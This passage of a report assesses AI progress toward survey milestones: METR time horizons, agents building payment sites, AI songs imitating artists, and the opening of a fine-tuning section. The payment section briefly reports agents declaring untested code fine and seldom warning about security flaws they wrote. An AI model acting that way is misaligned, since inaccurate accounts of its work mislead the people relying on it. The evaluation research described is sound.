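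The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought those figures were too low because people who find AI useful were less likely to join the study. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027.

The three forecasters combined several methods and gave medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland), assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's 90% date was 2070. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year.

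By November the group had turned to a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher," at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expected it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A METR report influenced them most. They calculated from it that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Newsroom America describes METR's report as heavily redacted. Outsiders can check a payment site themselves, but for these milestones they depend on what a few companies choose to disclose.

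### METR's measure of task length

A third alternative is to drop the single threshold and measure progress continuously. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to do software tasks and recorded how long the successful ones took. It then gave the same tasks to 12 language models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model, it estimated the "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A curve of this kind has the form

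P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half.

Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

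Every new model adds a data point, so forecasters don't have to wait years for one event to learn whether progress is speeding up. One lucky success also matters less when the result depends on more than two hundred tasks.

The length of models' time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within a month METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as "nearly saturated." Because so few long tasks were left for models to fail, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version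 of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

It's also unclear what a time horizon implies for anything outside the test, whereas with a single task everyone at least knows what result they are waiting for. Lifland and colleagues write that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

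Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the measure greatly overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations rely on a general index of model capability, so part of the gap may come from converting that index into time horizons. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

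## Building a payment site

The survey describes the payment site in one sentence, so respondents could have pictured anything from a T-shirt shop with a checkout button to a PayPal competitor. Whether AI can do the task in December 2026 depends on which of these they had in mind.

### The conditions of the task

The system starts from "a set of specifications." This could be a single page in everyday language, which would leave the system to decide what happens when an item sells out or a customer wants a refund. It could also be a long technical document, which would make the task easier because a person would already have done much of the design.

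"From scratch" presumably means without an existing site to modify. It can't mean that the system must write every line itself, since professional developers build nearly all websites from ready-made components.

The site needs both a frontend and a backend, but a convincing page may have no backend. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 604 backend tests, 389 database tests and 647 frontend tests.

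The phrase "secure payment integration" suggests connecting the site to a company such as Stripe, which handles card payments for other businesses. But in the main text of their paper, Grace and colleagues describe the task as "coding an entire payment processing site from scratch," which sounds more like building Stripe itself. Respondents saw the version with "integration," so most of them probably imagined the easier task. "Secure" is even vaguer, since it could mean only that card details travel over an encrypted connection, or that a professional attacker couldn't find a way into the site.

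Finally, nobody may help once the system has its specifications. A person can't try the site, report that the checkout button does nothing, and ask for a fix. But the system may test and correct its own work without a time limit, and the specifications may include account details.

### How an online card payment works

A typical payment through a provider such as Stripe goes like this:

1. The customer opens the checkout page. The shop's server works out the total from its own price list and asks the provider to set up a payment for that amount. It identifies itself with a secret key, a kind of password for software.
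2. The customer types the card number into a form that the provider supplies. The form sends the number straight to the provider, and the shop receives only a token, a string of characters that stands for the card and is of no use to a thief who lacks the shop's secret key.
3. The provider forwards the request through the card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it. The bank may first ask the customer to confirm the purchase in an app.
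4. The provider sends a confirmation message, called a webhook, to the shop's server. It includes a signature, a code computed from the message and a secret that only the provider and the shop know.
5. The server checks the signature, finds the order in its database and marks it as paid. The shop can then send the goods, and the money reaches its bank account some days later.

A site can get several of these steps wrong and still handle a test purchase correctly. If the server doesn't check the signature, anyone who finds the right address can send a fake confirmation and receive the goods for free. Genuine confirmations still work, so the owner has no reason to suspect a problem. A test purchase also works if the server accepts the price from the customer's browser, where the customer can change it.

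Double charging happens when a customer clicks twice, or when the connection drops before the server receives a reply and the server resends a request that had already succeeded. Developers prevent it by attaching an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the provider recognize a repeated request and charge only once. Providers sometimes send the same confirmation twice, so the server also has to check whether it has already processed an order before shipping it.

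The secret key must stay on the server. If a developer puts it in the code that runs in the browser, or publishes it with the rest of the code, the checkout will still work, but a stranger can use the key to issue refunds or read customers' records.

AI systems do make mistakes of this type. In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development* (2026), an AI wrote banking software that accepted transfers of negative amounts, which could let a customer take money from someone by "paying" them. The software also showed any logged-in user the details of any account whose number they could guess. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) lists the flaws that AI-written web applications tend to repeat for each feature. For submitting a payment, the typical flaw is that the site doesn't limit how often someone can try, which helps criminals find out which stolen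 card numbers still work.

### What an agent cannot supply

Building a payment processor is much harder than connecting to one. A processor has to exchange messages with card networks, store millions of card numbers under the industry's security rules, detect fraud and handle disputes. Much of this is software, which an agent might be able to write. But a processor also needs contracts with banks and card networks, and in many countries a license, and an agent can't get those by writing code.

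An ordinary shop faces a smaller version of the same problem. Before a payment provider pays out real money, it has to know whose money it is, so it asks for a legal name, proof of identity and a bank account. A person or company has to supply these and take responsibility for the business.

Stripe lets developers build and try out a site before any of this, in a test mode where no money moves. According to Rhumb (2026), which reviews software services for use by agents, test mode has the same kinds of requests, confirmations and error messages as the live service. Going live then mostly means replacing the test keys with live ones. If the owner opens the account first and includes the keys in the specifications, an agent could launch a real shop without violating the survey's condition about human input.

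### Tests of building whole applications

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, is the closest match to the survey's task. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and having an AI write the code.) It contains 100 specifications for web applications, such as a site for finding and reserving parking spaces, and 19 of the applications have to take payments through Stripe. Each model worked alone for up to five hours, with a terminal, a browser, a database and Stripe in test mode. The researchers prescribed the main software components and supplied all the keys.

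A second AI agent then tested each finished application in a browser by following fixed scripts, such as creating an account, writing a post and signing out. An application passed a script if at least 90% of the steps worked. When people carried out the same checks on 18 applications, they agreed with this agent on about 86% of the steps.

In March 2026, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the scripts on the 50 applications in the test set. The table shows how the results varied with the outside services an application needed.

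| Model | No outside services (37 apps) | Email only (4) | Stripe only (2) | Stripe and email (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 71% | 55% | 13% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 46% | 25% | 42% |
| Average of 16 models | 34% | 23% | 11% | 13% |

Over the nine applications with payments, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 38%. The sample is small, and these applications may have been harder for other reasons. Many of the scripts probably tested features unrelated to payment. Among applications that started successfully, the most common reason for a failed script was a feature the model had not built (47%), followed by trouble with signing up, logging in or user roles (20%). Errors in backend logic or stored data caused 2% of the failures.

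Models have improved a lot since then. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.5%, even though an application now passes a script only if every step works. Each application took the model 41 minutes and cost $22 on average. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.5% at about $3 per application. These scores aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones, because Vals AI also repaired some faulty scripts and added a second model that discards failures caused by the testing agent.

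The December results don't separate out the applications with payments, and the overall score is weak evidence of how well models did on them. If Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 90% on the 41 other applications, it would need only 54% on the nine with payments to reach its overall score. Vals AI also notes that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. A shop owner would care more about that than about the average, since customers might still be unable to pay on a site where 84% of the features work.

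### Stripe's own test

Stripe has tested the payment part more directly, with a benchmark published in March 2026 of 11 tasks based on the work its business customers do. The company gave agents existing code, a database, a browser and test keys (Liang and Ho, *Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?*). In one task, an agent had to replace an old card form with Stripe's newer checkout page, then buy something from the shop to prove that the page worked. The graders could check Stripe's records for a matching payment, so an agent couldn't pass by producing a page that only looked right.

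Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on the four tasks that involved both a frontend and a backend. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two sets of exercises about particular Stripe products. Liang and Ho chose hard tasks hoping to stump the models, and the results surprised them.

The agents failed in ways that a customer would discover before the owner did. A few agents upgraded some code, tested it with a customer who didn't exist, and received an error. They concluded that the code was fine because the error was a proper Stripe error. Another agent clicked in the wrong place on the checkout page, could no longer type, and gave up, although refreshing the page would have solved the problem. Liang and Ho write that "payments require 100% accuracy," and 92% falls short of that standard.

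These tasks started from existing code, so they don't meet the "from scratch" condition. They are also few, and both models are old. Still, they show that connecting payments was not a serious obstacle even for models from the start of the year. *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* (Banna) goes further and calls agents "fully capable" of integrating with services like Stripe without help. Stripe earns money when people build shops, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also sees more payment code than almost anyone. It reports that agents make 70% of the requests for Stripe resources that come through its command-line tool.

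A technical adviser at Stripe who reviews large customers' integrations is more cautious. In Stripe's *Reading the signals*, the adviser writes that after a few prompts the payment runs from end to end and "the demo passes," but that the software may still not do what the business wants with the money.

### Tests of security

Neither benchmark measures whether an attacker could break into the finished software, and Tran and colleagues say they did not look for security flaws. Other researchers have looked for such flaws, but mostly in backends and other software that don't involve payments.

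*BaxBench* (2025) set the pattern of testing whether each generated program works and then attacking it. Its 392 tasks combine 28 backend descriptions with 14 programming frameworks. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. For a typical model, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a security score alone rewards broken code, because an application that doesn't run survives every attack.

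By October 2026 the code usually worked, but it was often still insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around 150 real security flaws and asked agents to write it again from descriptions that didn't mention security. They did this for each flaw at three scales (a function, whole files, and a large part of the project), which made 450 tasks. Five of the six models wrote working code about 90% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the benchmark's attacks on 25.1% of the tasks.

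In one attempt, for example, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a component that imports archives of data. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they revealed. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a standard function that also runs instructions hidden in them.

These numbers make ordinary AI-written code look worse than it is. Every task comes from a place where human developers had made a mistake, and the researchers favored the more complicated cases. The survey's task also mentions security, which these task descriptions left out. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, but nearly half of its working solutions were still open to attack.

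A payment site would probably suffer most from the security flaws that agents are worst at avoiding. Without the reminder, the six models wrote secure, working code in 34% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, 18% when the program had to control who could do what, and under 1% when it had to avoid revealing private information. A reminder hardly helped with private information. Memory errors, which the models avoided most often, are rarely a concern in the languages people use for web shops. Wu and colleagues suggest that a good programmer writes memory checks out of habit, whereas deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program.

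Small risks also add up over a whole site. If serious flaws could occur in ten places, and an agent has a 95% chance of avoiding each one independently of the others, the chance that the site has none of them is only about 60%.

A lab could probably do much better than these scores if it tried. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, studied cases in which agents had written a particular flaw into existing projects. When asked to review their own code for bugs, the agents found the flaw about 70% of the time on average, though they had almost never warned anyone about it unasked. A lab could build such a review into its system without involving a human. Different models also tend to avoid different flaws. On 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested succeeded, while the best single model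 succeeded on 25%, so one model could usefully check another's work.

Sun and colleagues mainly tested whether agents imitate the code around them. They had agents write 96 new backends next to existing applications that the backends didn't depend on. Compared with having no neighboring applications, insecure neighbors lowered the share of backends that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbors raised it by 4.4 points. A site built from scratch has no neighbors, so neither effect applies.

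Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found an average pass rate of 56% on the company's security tests across more than 100 models, with no improvement over four years. The best of the 11 models added in 2026 reached 68%. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, so its results call for some caution, but they are consistent with the academic ones. Models have become much better at writing code that works, but the security of that code has not improved as much.

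### Code that a maintainer would accept

After the site opens, someone also has to update its code without breaking it when prices, tax rules or Stripe's software change. The survey doesn't require the code to be easy to maintain, but a professional client would.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to measure this. For its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would be willing to merge (accept into the project). Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how an earlier version was scored. Each submission receives points on a weighted list of criteria, but it gets zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential. The result is an average over five attempts.

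Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. If the new version keeps the earlier scoring, that score is an average number of points, and the share of changes a maintainer would merge could be higher or lower.

FrontierCode consists of difficult problems in large existing projects, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent can build a small online shop. It is more relevant to whether an agent can add subscriptions a year later, when the shop has grown.

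### Verdicts for December 2026

| Reading of the task | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Build a small shop that takes test payments through a provider, with keys supplied | Demonstrated |
| Build one in which every requested feature works, nearly every time | Not yet |
| Build one that passes a professional security audit | Probably feasible, but no public demonstration |
| Take real money, with an account that the owner has already opened | Feasible, with the same security risks |
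| Open the merchant account as well | Not without a person or company to own it |
| Build and operate a payment processor | Not demonstrated, and impossible without contracts and licenses |

The first verdict rests on several pieces of evidence because none matches the survey's task exactly. The agents in Vibe Code Bench started from scratch, but the published scores don't show how many of the payments went through. Stripe checked the payments, but its agents started from existing code. It would be surprising if agents could build from scratch and get payments working but not do both together, and Stripe's adviser describes seeing agents do this.

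The result of the security audit is less certain. Agents often write secure code for individual tasks, and a leading lab with a year to work could review the code, have other models attack it, and repeatedly fix the flaws. A small shop could also use a checkout page run by its payment provider, which removes many opportunities for mistakes. However, nobody seems to have published an independent audit of a payment site that an agent built alone.

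The survey question was about feasibility, not reliability, so the task is feasible as most respondents probably understood it. Someone who takes "secure" to mean the site would pass an audit could reasonably say the task's feasibility is still unproven.

### What the task shows about software ability

The models that build these sites are general-purpose, so their success is some evidence of broad ability. Building a whole application also takes more than the ability to fix isolated bugs, because a model must keep many parts consistent and notice when they don't fit together. MiniMax M2.5 was only 2.8 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench, which consists of isolated bug fixes, but 42.7 points behind on Vibe Code Bench. Across the 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested, those that opened their own application in a browser more often also scored higher, with a correlation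 of 0.72.

Online shops are also among the most common things that programmers build, and models' training data contains many examples of them. Agents seem to rely on these examples. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, agents consistently recommend an older, needlessly complicated way of taking payments, probably because so much old code and advice recommends it. An agent that can build a familiar kind of site may do much worse on software with few precedents, even if both would take a person the same amount of time. This is also a reason not to read too much into METR's measure of task length.

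Agents now do most of what a specification asks, but the security results suggest that they often miss what an experienced developer would do without being asked, such as refusing a negative payment. Someone who hires a developer to build an online shop is also paying for that judgment, which a test of only the listed features doesn't measure.

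## Writing a song that passes for a known artist's

News reports about AI music often conflate three achievements. The first is making a song that listeners can't tell from a human-made one, regardless of the artist. The second is making a song good enough for the US Top 40, which was a separate task in the survey. The third, the survey's imitation task, is making a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new song by a particular artist.

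A system could manage any one of these without the others. A dull piano ballad might pass for human work but never chart, and a song can become a hit even if everyone knows a machine made it. Imitating a known artist is harder in one respect, because fans know the artist's voice and habits in detail. But the song only has to be as good as the artist's other new songs, many of which never chart.

The year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of doing the imitation task was 2026 in the 2016 wave, 2027 in the 2022 wave and no later than 2028 in the 2023 wave. Because 2028 is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic after 2022. The abstract of the 2023 wave's preprint mentions the song, but the journal version's abstract doesn't. The Top 40 song has a separate forecast, which depends partly on whether respondents are asked for probabilities at fixed years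 or for years at fixed probabilities.

### How AI systems make songs

A digital recording contains tens of thousands of numbers per second, too many for a model to predict one at a time, so song generators usually work with a compressed form of the sound. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types of generator. An autoregressive system, such as MusicGen, predicts the next short piece of compressed sound from the pieces before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. A diffusion system, such as Stable Audio Open, starts with random noise and removes it step by step until music is left. Flow-matching systems also start with noise, but they learn a more direct route from noise to music. In each case, the user's description steers the result.

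The best-known commercial services, Suno and Udio, produce whole songs with singing from a short typed request. Users can also write the lyrics themselves. The companies keep the details of their systems private.

Liu and colleagues found several recurring flaws in AI-generated music. Some songs have chord progressions that sound wrong for their style, or instrumental parts that no player could physically perform. Others have regular patterns in their frequencies, created when the system expands compressed sound to full quality. People may not hear these patterns, but software can detect them. A song that is easy for software to identify could therefore still meet the survey's criterion, which is only whether it fools listeners.

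Imitating an artist also means copying the voice. Voice-conversion software makes a recording of one singer sound like another while keeping the words, melody and timing. In April 2023, six months before the survey, an anonymous producer used AI imitations of Drake and the Weeknd on the song "Heart on My Sleeve," which spread widely online. The producer said a person wrote and sang the song before software changed the voice.

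Composing in an artist's style is a different skill and doesn't require a voice. *Apollo* (2025) defines style imitation as generating new pieces that an unbiased observer would assign to a given body of work. This is a lower standard than the survey's, because a listener may recognize that a chorale is in the style of Bach without believing that Bach wrote it.

AI could already copy voices well a few years ago. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reports an experiment with speech in which the typical listener judged an AI clone and a real recording to be the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two people with similar voices. Singing may be harder to copy because singers use a wider range of pitch and expression, but a backing track can hide small flaws.

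*Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal* (2025) calls the best singing clones "virtually indistinguishable from authentic recordings," but as a reason for its research, not a finding. Software could still find differences in 2024, when the models trained for *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues) recognized real singers well but were worse at naming the singer whose voice had been cloned.

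### "Indistinguishable" as a test

In a two-choice trial, a listener hears a real song by the artist and an imitation, in random order, and says which is the imitation. Someone who hears no difference has to guess and will be right half the time, so "indistinguishable" means 50% accuracy. Accuracy well below 50% would also reveal a difference. If 70% of listeners chose the imitation as the real song, they would be hearing a difference but misinterpreting it.

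Researchers often conclude that listeners can't tell the songs apart if their accuracy doesn't differ significantly from 50%. This is a mistake, because a small study may miss a real ability. Suppose listeners are right in 55 of 100 trials. People who were only guessing would get at least 55 right about 18% of the time, and people with a true accuracy of 60% would get 55 or fewer right about 18% of the time, so the result fits both explanations about equally well.

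A better method is to choose a margin in advance, such as 55%, and ask whether the data put accuracy below it. If listeners are right in exactly half of n independent trials, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.25 / n).

This falls below 0.55 once n reaches about 270. But a study with 270 trials has only about an even chance of success, because listeners who are only guessing will be right more than half the time in about half of such studies. The last column of the table shows how many trials give an 80% chance of success if listeners can't tell the difference.

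| Accuracy to rule out | Trials needed if exactly half are correct | Trials needed for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 70 | 155 |
| 55% or more | 270 | 620 |
| 52% or more | 1,700 | 3,900 |

These numbers assume independent trials. Ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people, because some people are better at recognizing imitations. Likewise, if a thousand people judge the same two songs, the researchers learn a lot about those songs but little about the system's other songs.

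*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) tested a model that composes in the style of Beethoven. Of 20 listeners with at least 11 years of musical education, nine correctly identified the human piece, nine chose the machine's, and two were unsure. The paper concludes that the model's music is indistinguishable from Beethoven's "even to expert listeners." But nine correct answers out of 18 are consistent with a true accuracy as high as about 70%, and the experts all judged the same two pieces.

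*Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) objects that such tests confuse passing for human with artistic success and reward imitation over creativity. That is a good reason not to use them to judge the quality of AI music, but the objection doesn't apply here because the milestone survey asked specifically about imitation.

### How the choice of listeners, clips and artist changes the result

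Suppose one listener in ten can identify the imitation 95% of the time and everyone else guesses. Average accuracy is then 54.5%, which a large enough study would find to be below the 55% margin, even though some listeners are almost never fooled. The survey specifies experienced listeners, so a test should recruit devoted fans or musicians and report their results separately.

Short clips make imitation easier. If a listener had a 5% chance of noticing a flaw in any ten seconds of a song, and guessed when they noticed nothing, their accuracy would be 52.5% on a ten-second clip. A song of three minutes and 20 seconds would give them 20 chances to notice a flaw, raising their accuracy to about 82%. A researcher could therefore get either result from the same song, depending on how much of it they played.

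A fair test also needs genuine songs that the listeners haven't heard. An experienced Taylor Swift listener knows everything she has released, so they would recognize the released song and identify the other one as the fake. Usually only the artist and the record company have unreleased songs.

Swift is only the survey's example of "a particular artist," so a lab could choose someone easier to imitate. A singer with hundreds of similar recordings gives a model plenty to learn from, and fans of a singer who already uses heavy vocal effects won't be suspicious of a voice that sounds artificial. Success with such an artist would meet the wording of the task, although most respondents probably had someone like Swift in mind.

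### What listening studies have found

In November 2025, the streaming company Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human music. The polling firm Ipsos had played three tracks, two of them made entirely by AI, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

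The 97% figure presumably counts everyone who made at least one mistake, so a person who was right about two of the three tracks still failed. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of guessers would fail. If the survey was scored this way, its listeners did worse than guessers. Perhaps many of them shared a wrong idea of what AI music sounds like, or perhaps Ipsos counted "don't know" as a failure. The survey tested only three tracks, and none of them imitated a particular artist. Deezer also promotes its own software for detecting AI music, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

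Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 and paired them with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each of 308 listeners judged two random pairs and two pairs in which the songs shared a genre and sounded alike, according to similarity-measuring software. For each pair, they could answer that one song, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they didn't know.

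| Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 53% |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, songs with lyrics only | 75% |

These percentages cover only the 57% of answers in which the listener picked one song as the AI's. The result for random pairs wasn't significantly different from guessing, but with roughly 350 answers, a true accuracy of 57% would also fit.

Similar pairs probably made the task easier because the songs had fewer irrelevant differences. An odd voice is easier to notice when comparing two similar pop songs than when comparing a metal song with a hip-hop song. A real Swift song and an imitation would be a similar pair with lyrics, so the 75% result is the most relevant of the three to the survey's task.

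Experience helped too. In the study's statistical model, people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly as people with less than a year of practice. Those who already knew about AI music services had about 2.4 times the odds of those who didn't. Years of formal musical education gave no such advantage. Listeners mentioned the vocals most often in explaining their answers.

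The songs in that test are now almost two years old or older, and the systems have improved. In *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 people with experience in making music compared current generators and preferred Qwen-Music to Suno V5 in 55% of pairs. Because this comparison was between machines, it doesn't show whether either could pass for human.

Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, came closer to imitating a particular person. They trained a small model on the melodies of 16 vocal works by one composer, then asked 71 listeners with musical training to identify the origin of 18 melodies. Each melody came straight from the model, was a model melody that the composer had revised, or was the composer's own, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Listeners identified the composer's own melodies correctly 45% of the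 time and did little better than chance on the rest. The study collected almost 1,300 judgments, enough to detect even this slight ability.

The result suggests that a model can learn how one person writes melodies from very little material. However, the listeners didn't need to know the composer's work, as a fan would, and they heard no singing, lyrics or production, where listeners in Figueiredo and colleagues' test found most of their clues.

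### AI songs on the charts

Several AI acts attracted large audiences in 2025. DW reports that the band Velvet Sundown had a million monthly listeners on Spotify before it revealed itself as a "synthetic music project." "Walk My Walk," by the virtual singer Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads, though a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

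The hits of 2026 were much bigger, but people had a part in all of them:

- A version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums reached No. 2 among Australian singles in May, as ROCK 102 WAQY's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026) describes. People had written the song decades earlier.
- "Rubberz," by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, had reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, by early August.
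- "The Adult I Dreamed Of," by MEOMURU, went to No. 1 on South Korea's Melon chart on November 13. Pyo (2026), in *AI music tops local chart*, reports that two producers wrote the lyrics, used Suno to generate the melody, arrangement and vocals, and then refined the result. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) credits Suno with only the vocals.

Nobody outside the studio knows exactly how much of Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" was made by AI. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated...* (2026) reports that Treblo, a company that makes a song generator, released a tool for recognizing its own output, and that the tool rated the song "very likely Treblo." A co-founder also said that someone appeared to have used the company's model. *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026)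 reports that the rapper, after months of denials, admitted that AI was involved but said it had nothing to do with the recording. A producer thinks the rapper layered his own voice over a finished AI song.

A high chart position shows that many people chose to play or buy a song, not that they believed a human made it. "Rubberz" became a hit even though listeners suspected before its release that it was made with AI. Stereogum calls its singing "faux-Morrissey," after the former singer of the Smiths. The imitation is recognizable, but there is no sign that listeners mistook the song for a new one by Morrissey.

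Chart position also depends on more than the quality of a song. Fenix Flexin already had fans from the group Shoreline Mafia, and MEOMURU's song spread as background music for short videos. Some streams may also be fraudulent. Deezer says that up to 70% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service are, usually to collect royalties.

Charts may soon become less useful as evidence of how well AI can write songs. Australia's record industry now requires that people wrote a charting song and performed its lead vocal and main instruments. The three largest record companies want similar limits worldwide. If Billboard adopted such a rule, AI songs could disappear from the Top 40 even if AI got better at writing hits.

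### Why nobody runs the exact test openly

To run the survey's test, a lab would probably train a model on one artist's recordings, copy the artist's voice, and play the results to fans. Each step carries legal risk. In 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio for training on the labels' recordings without permission. ArtistDirect reports that Warner has since settled with both companies and Universal has settled with Udio.

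Copyright protects particular songs and recordings but generally not a style, so writing a song in Swift's style is usually lawful. Copying her voice is riskier. In 1988 a US appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her, although Ford had permission to use the song. In 2024 Tennessee passed a law that protects people's voices from unauthorized imitation by AI. If a company proved it could produce perfect Swift songs, she could use that proof as evidence in a lawsuit against it.

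Commercial services also try to stop users from imitating known artists. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno's latest version, v6, still blocks direct requests for a song that imitates a known artist. The block limits what the public can test, but it isn't evidence that the underlying model couldn't produce such a song. Suno also said it would retire its older models, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, so researchers won't be able to make new songs with the versions that earlier studies tested.

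An artist could remove most of these obstacles by taking part. Rolling Stone India reports that Warner's agreement with Suno lets artists opt in to the use of their name, voice and compositions in new AI songs. Suno hadn't yet released the product for this when v6 came out in September 2026. A willing singer could supply unreleased songs for comparison, and a few hundred fans could judge them before the album came out.

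### How far AI has got

AI has made songs that casual listeners can't tell from human work. Velvet Sundown's audience and the results for random pairs both suggest this, though neither meets the 55% margin. No one has yet shown that AI can do the same for experienced listeners who compare similar songs closely. The best evidence that it can't comes from songs made before March 2025, so that evidence may well be out of date.

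**A song good enough for the US Top 40** is feasible. "Rubberz" was 18 places short in early August, and a largely AI-made song has topped the main Korean chart. The remaining gap probably has more to do with promotion than with music. Neither song is a clean demonstration, though, because the survey's task requires the system to produce the complete song, and people helped make both.

AI could probably produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist, but nobody appears to have demonstrated this publicly. Voice copying is good enough to fool many people, and commercial systems write songs that millions enjoy. A leading lab with a year to work could train on one artist's whole catalog, generate thousands of songs and let experts choose the best, since the milestone's wording allows human help. The main doubt is whether devoted fans would still notice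 something wrong with the singing or the lyrics. Ordinary listeners who weren't fans could do that in three cases out of four with Suno's older songs.

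## Fine-tuning a language model without help

In the fine-tuning task, an AI system has to download a language model that someone else has released, train it a little further, and raise its score on a benchmark. It doesn't have to train itself or build a new model. The downloaded model can be far smaller than the one doing the work, which is no more capable afterward. The task can still sound like an AI improving itself, and Grace and colleagues encourage that reading a little by using it as their example of "AI-driven AI progress." Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* states the task correctly but goes straight on to the automation of AI research as a whole.

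### How fine-tuning works

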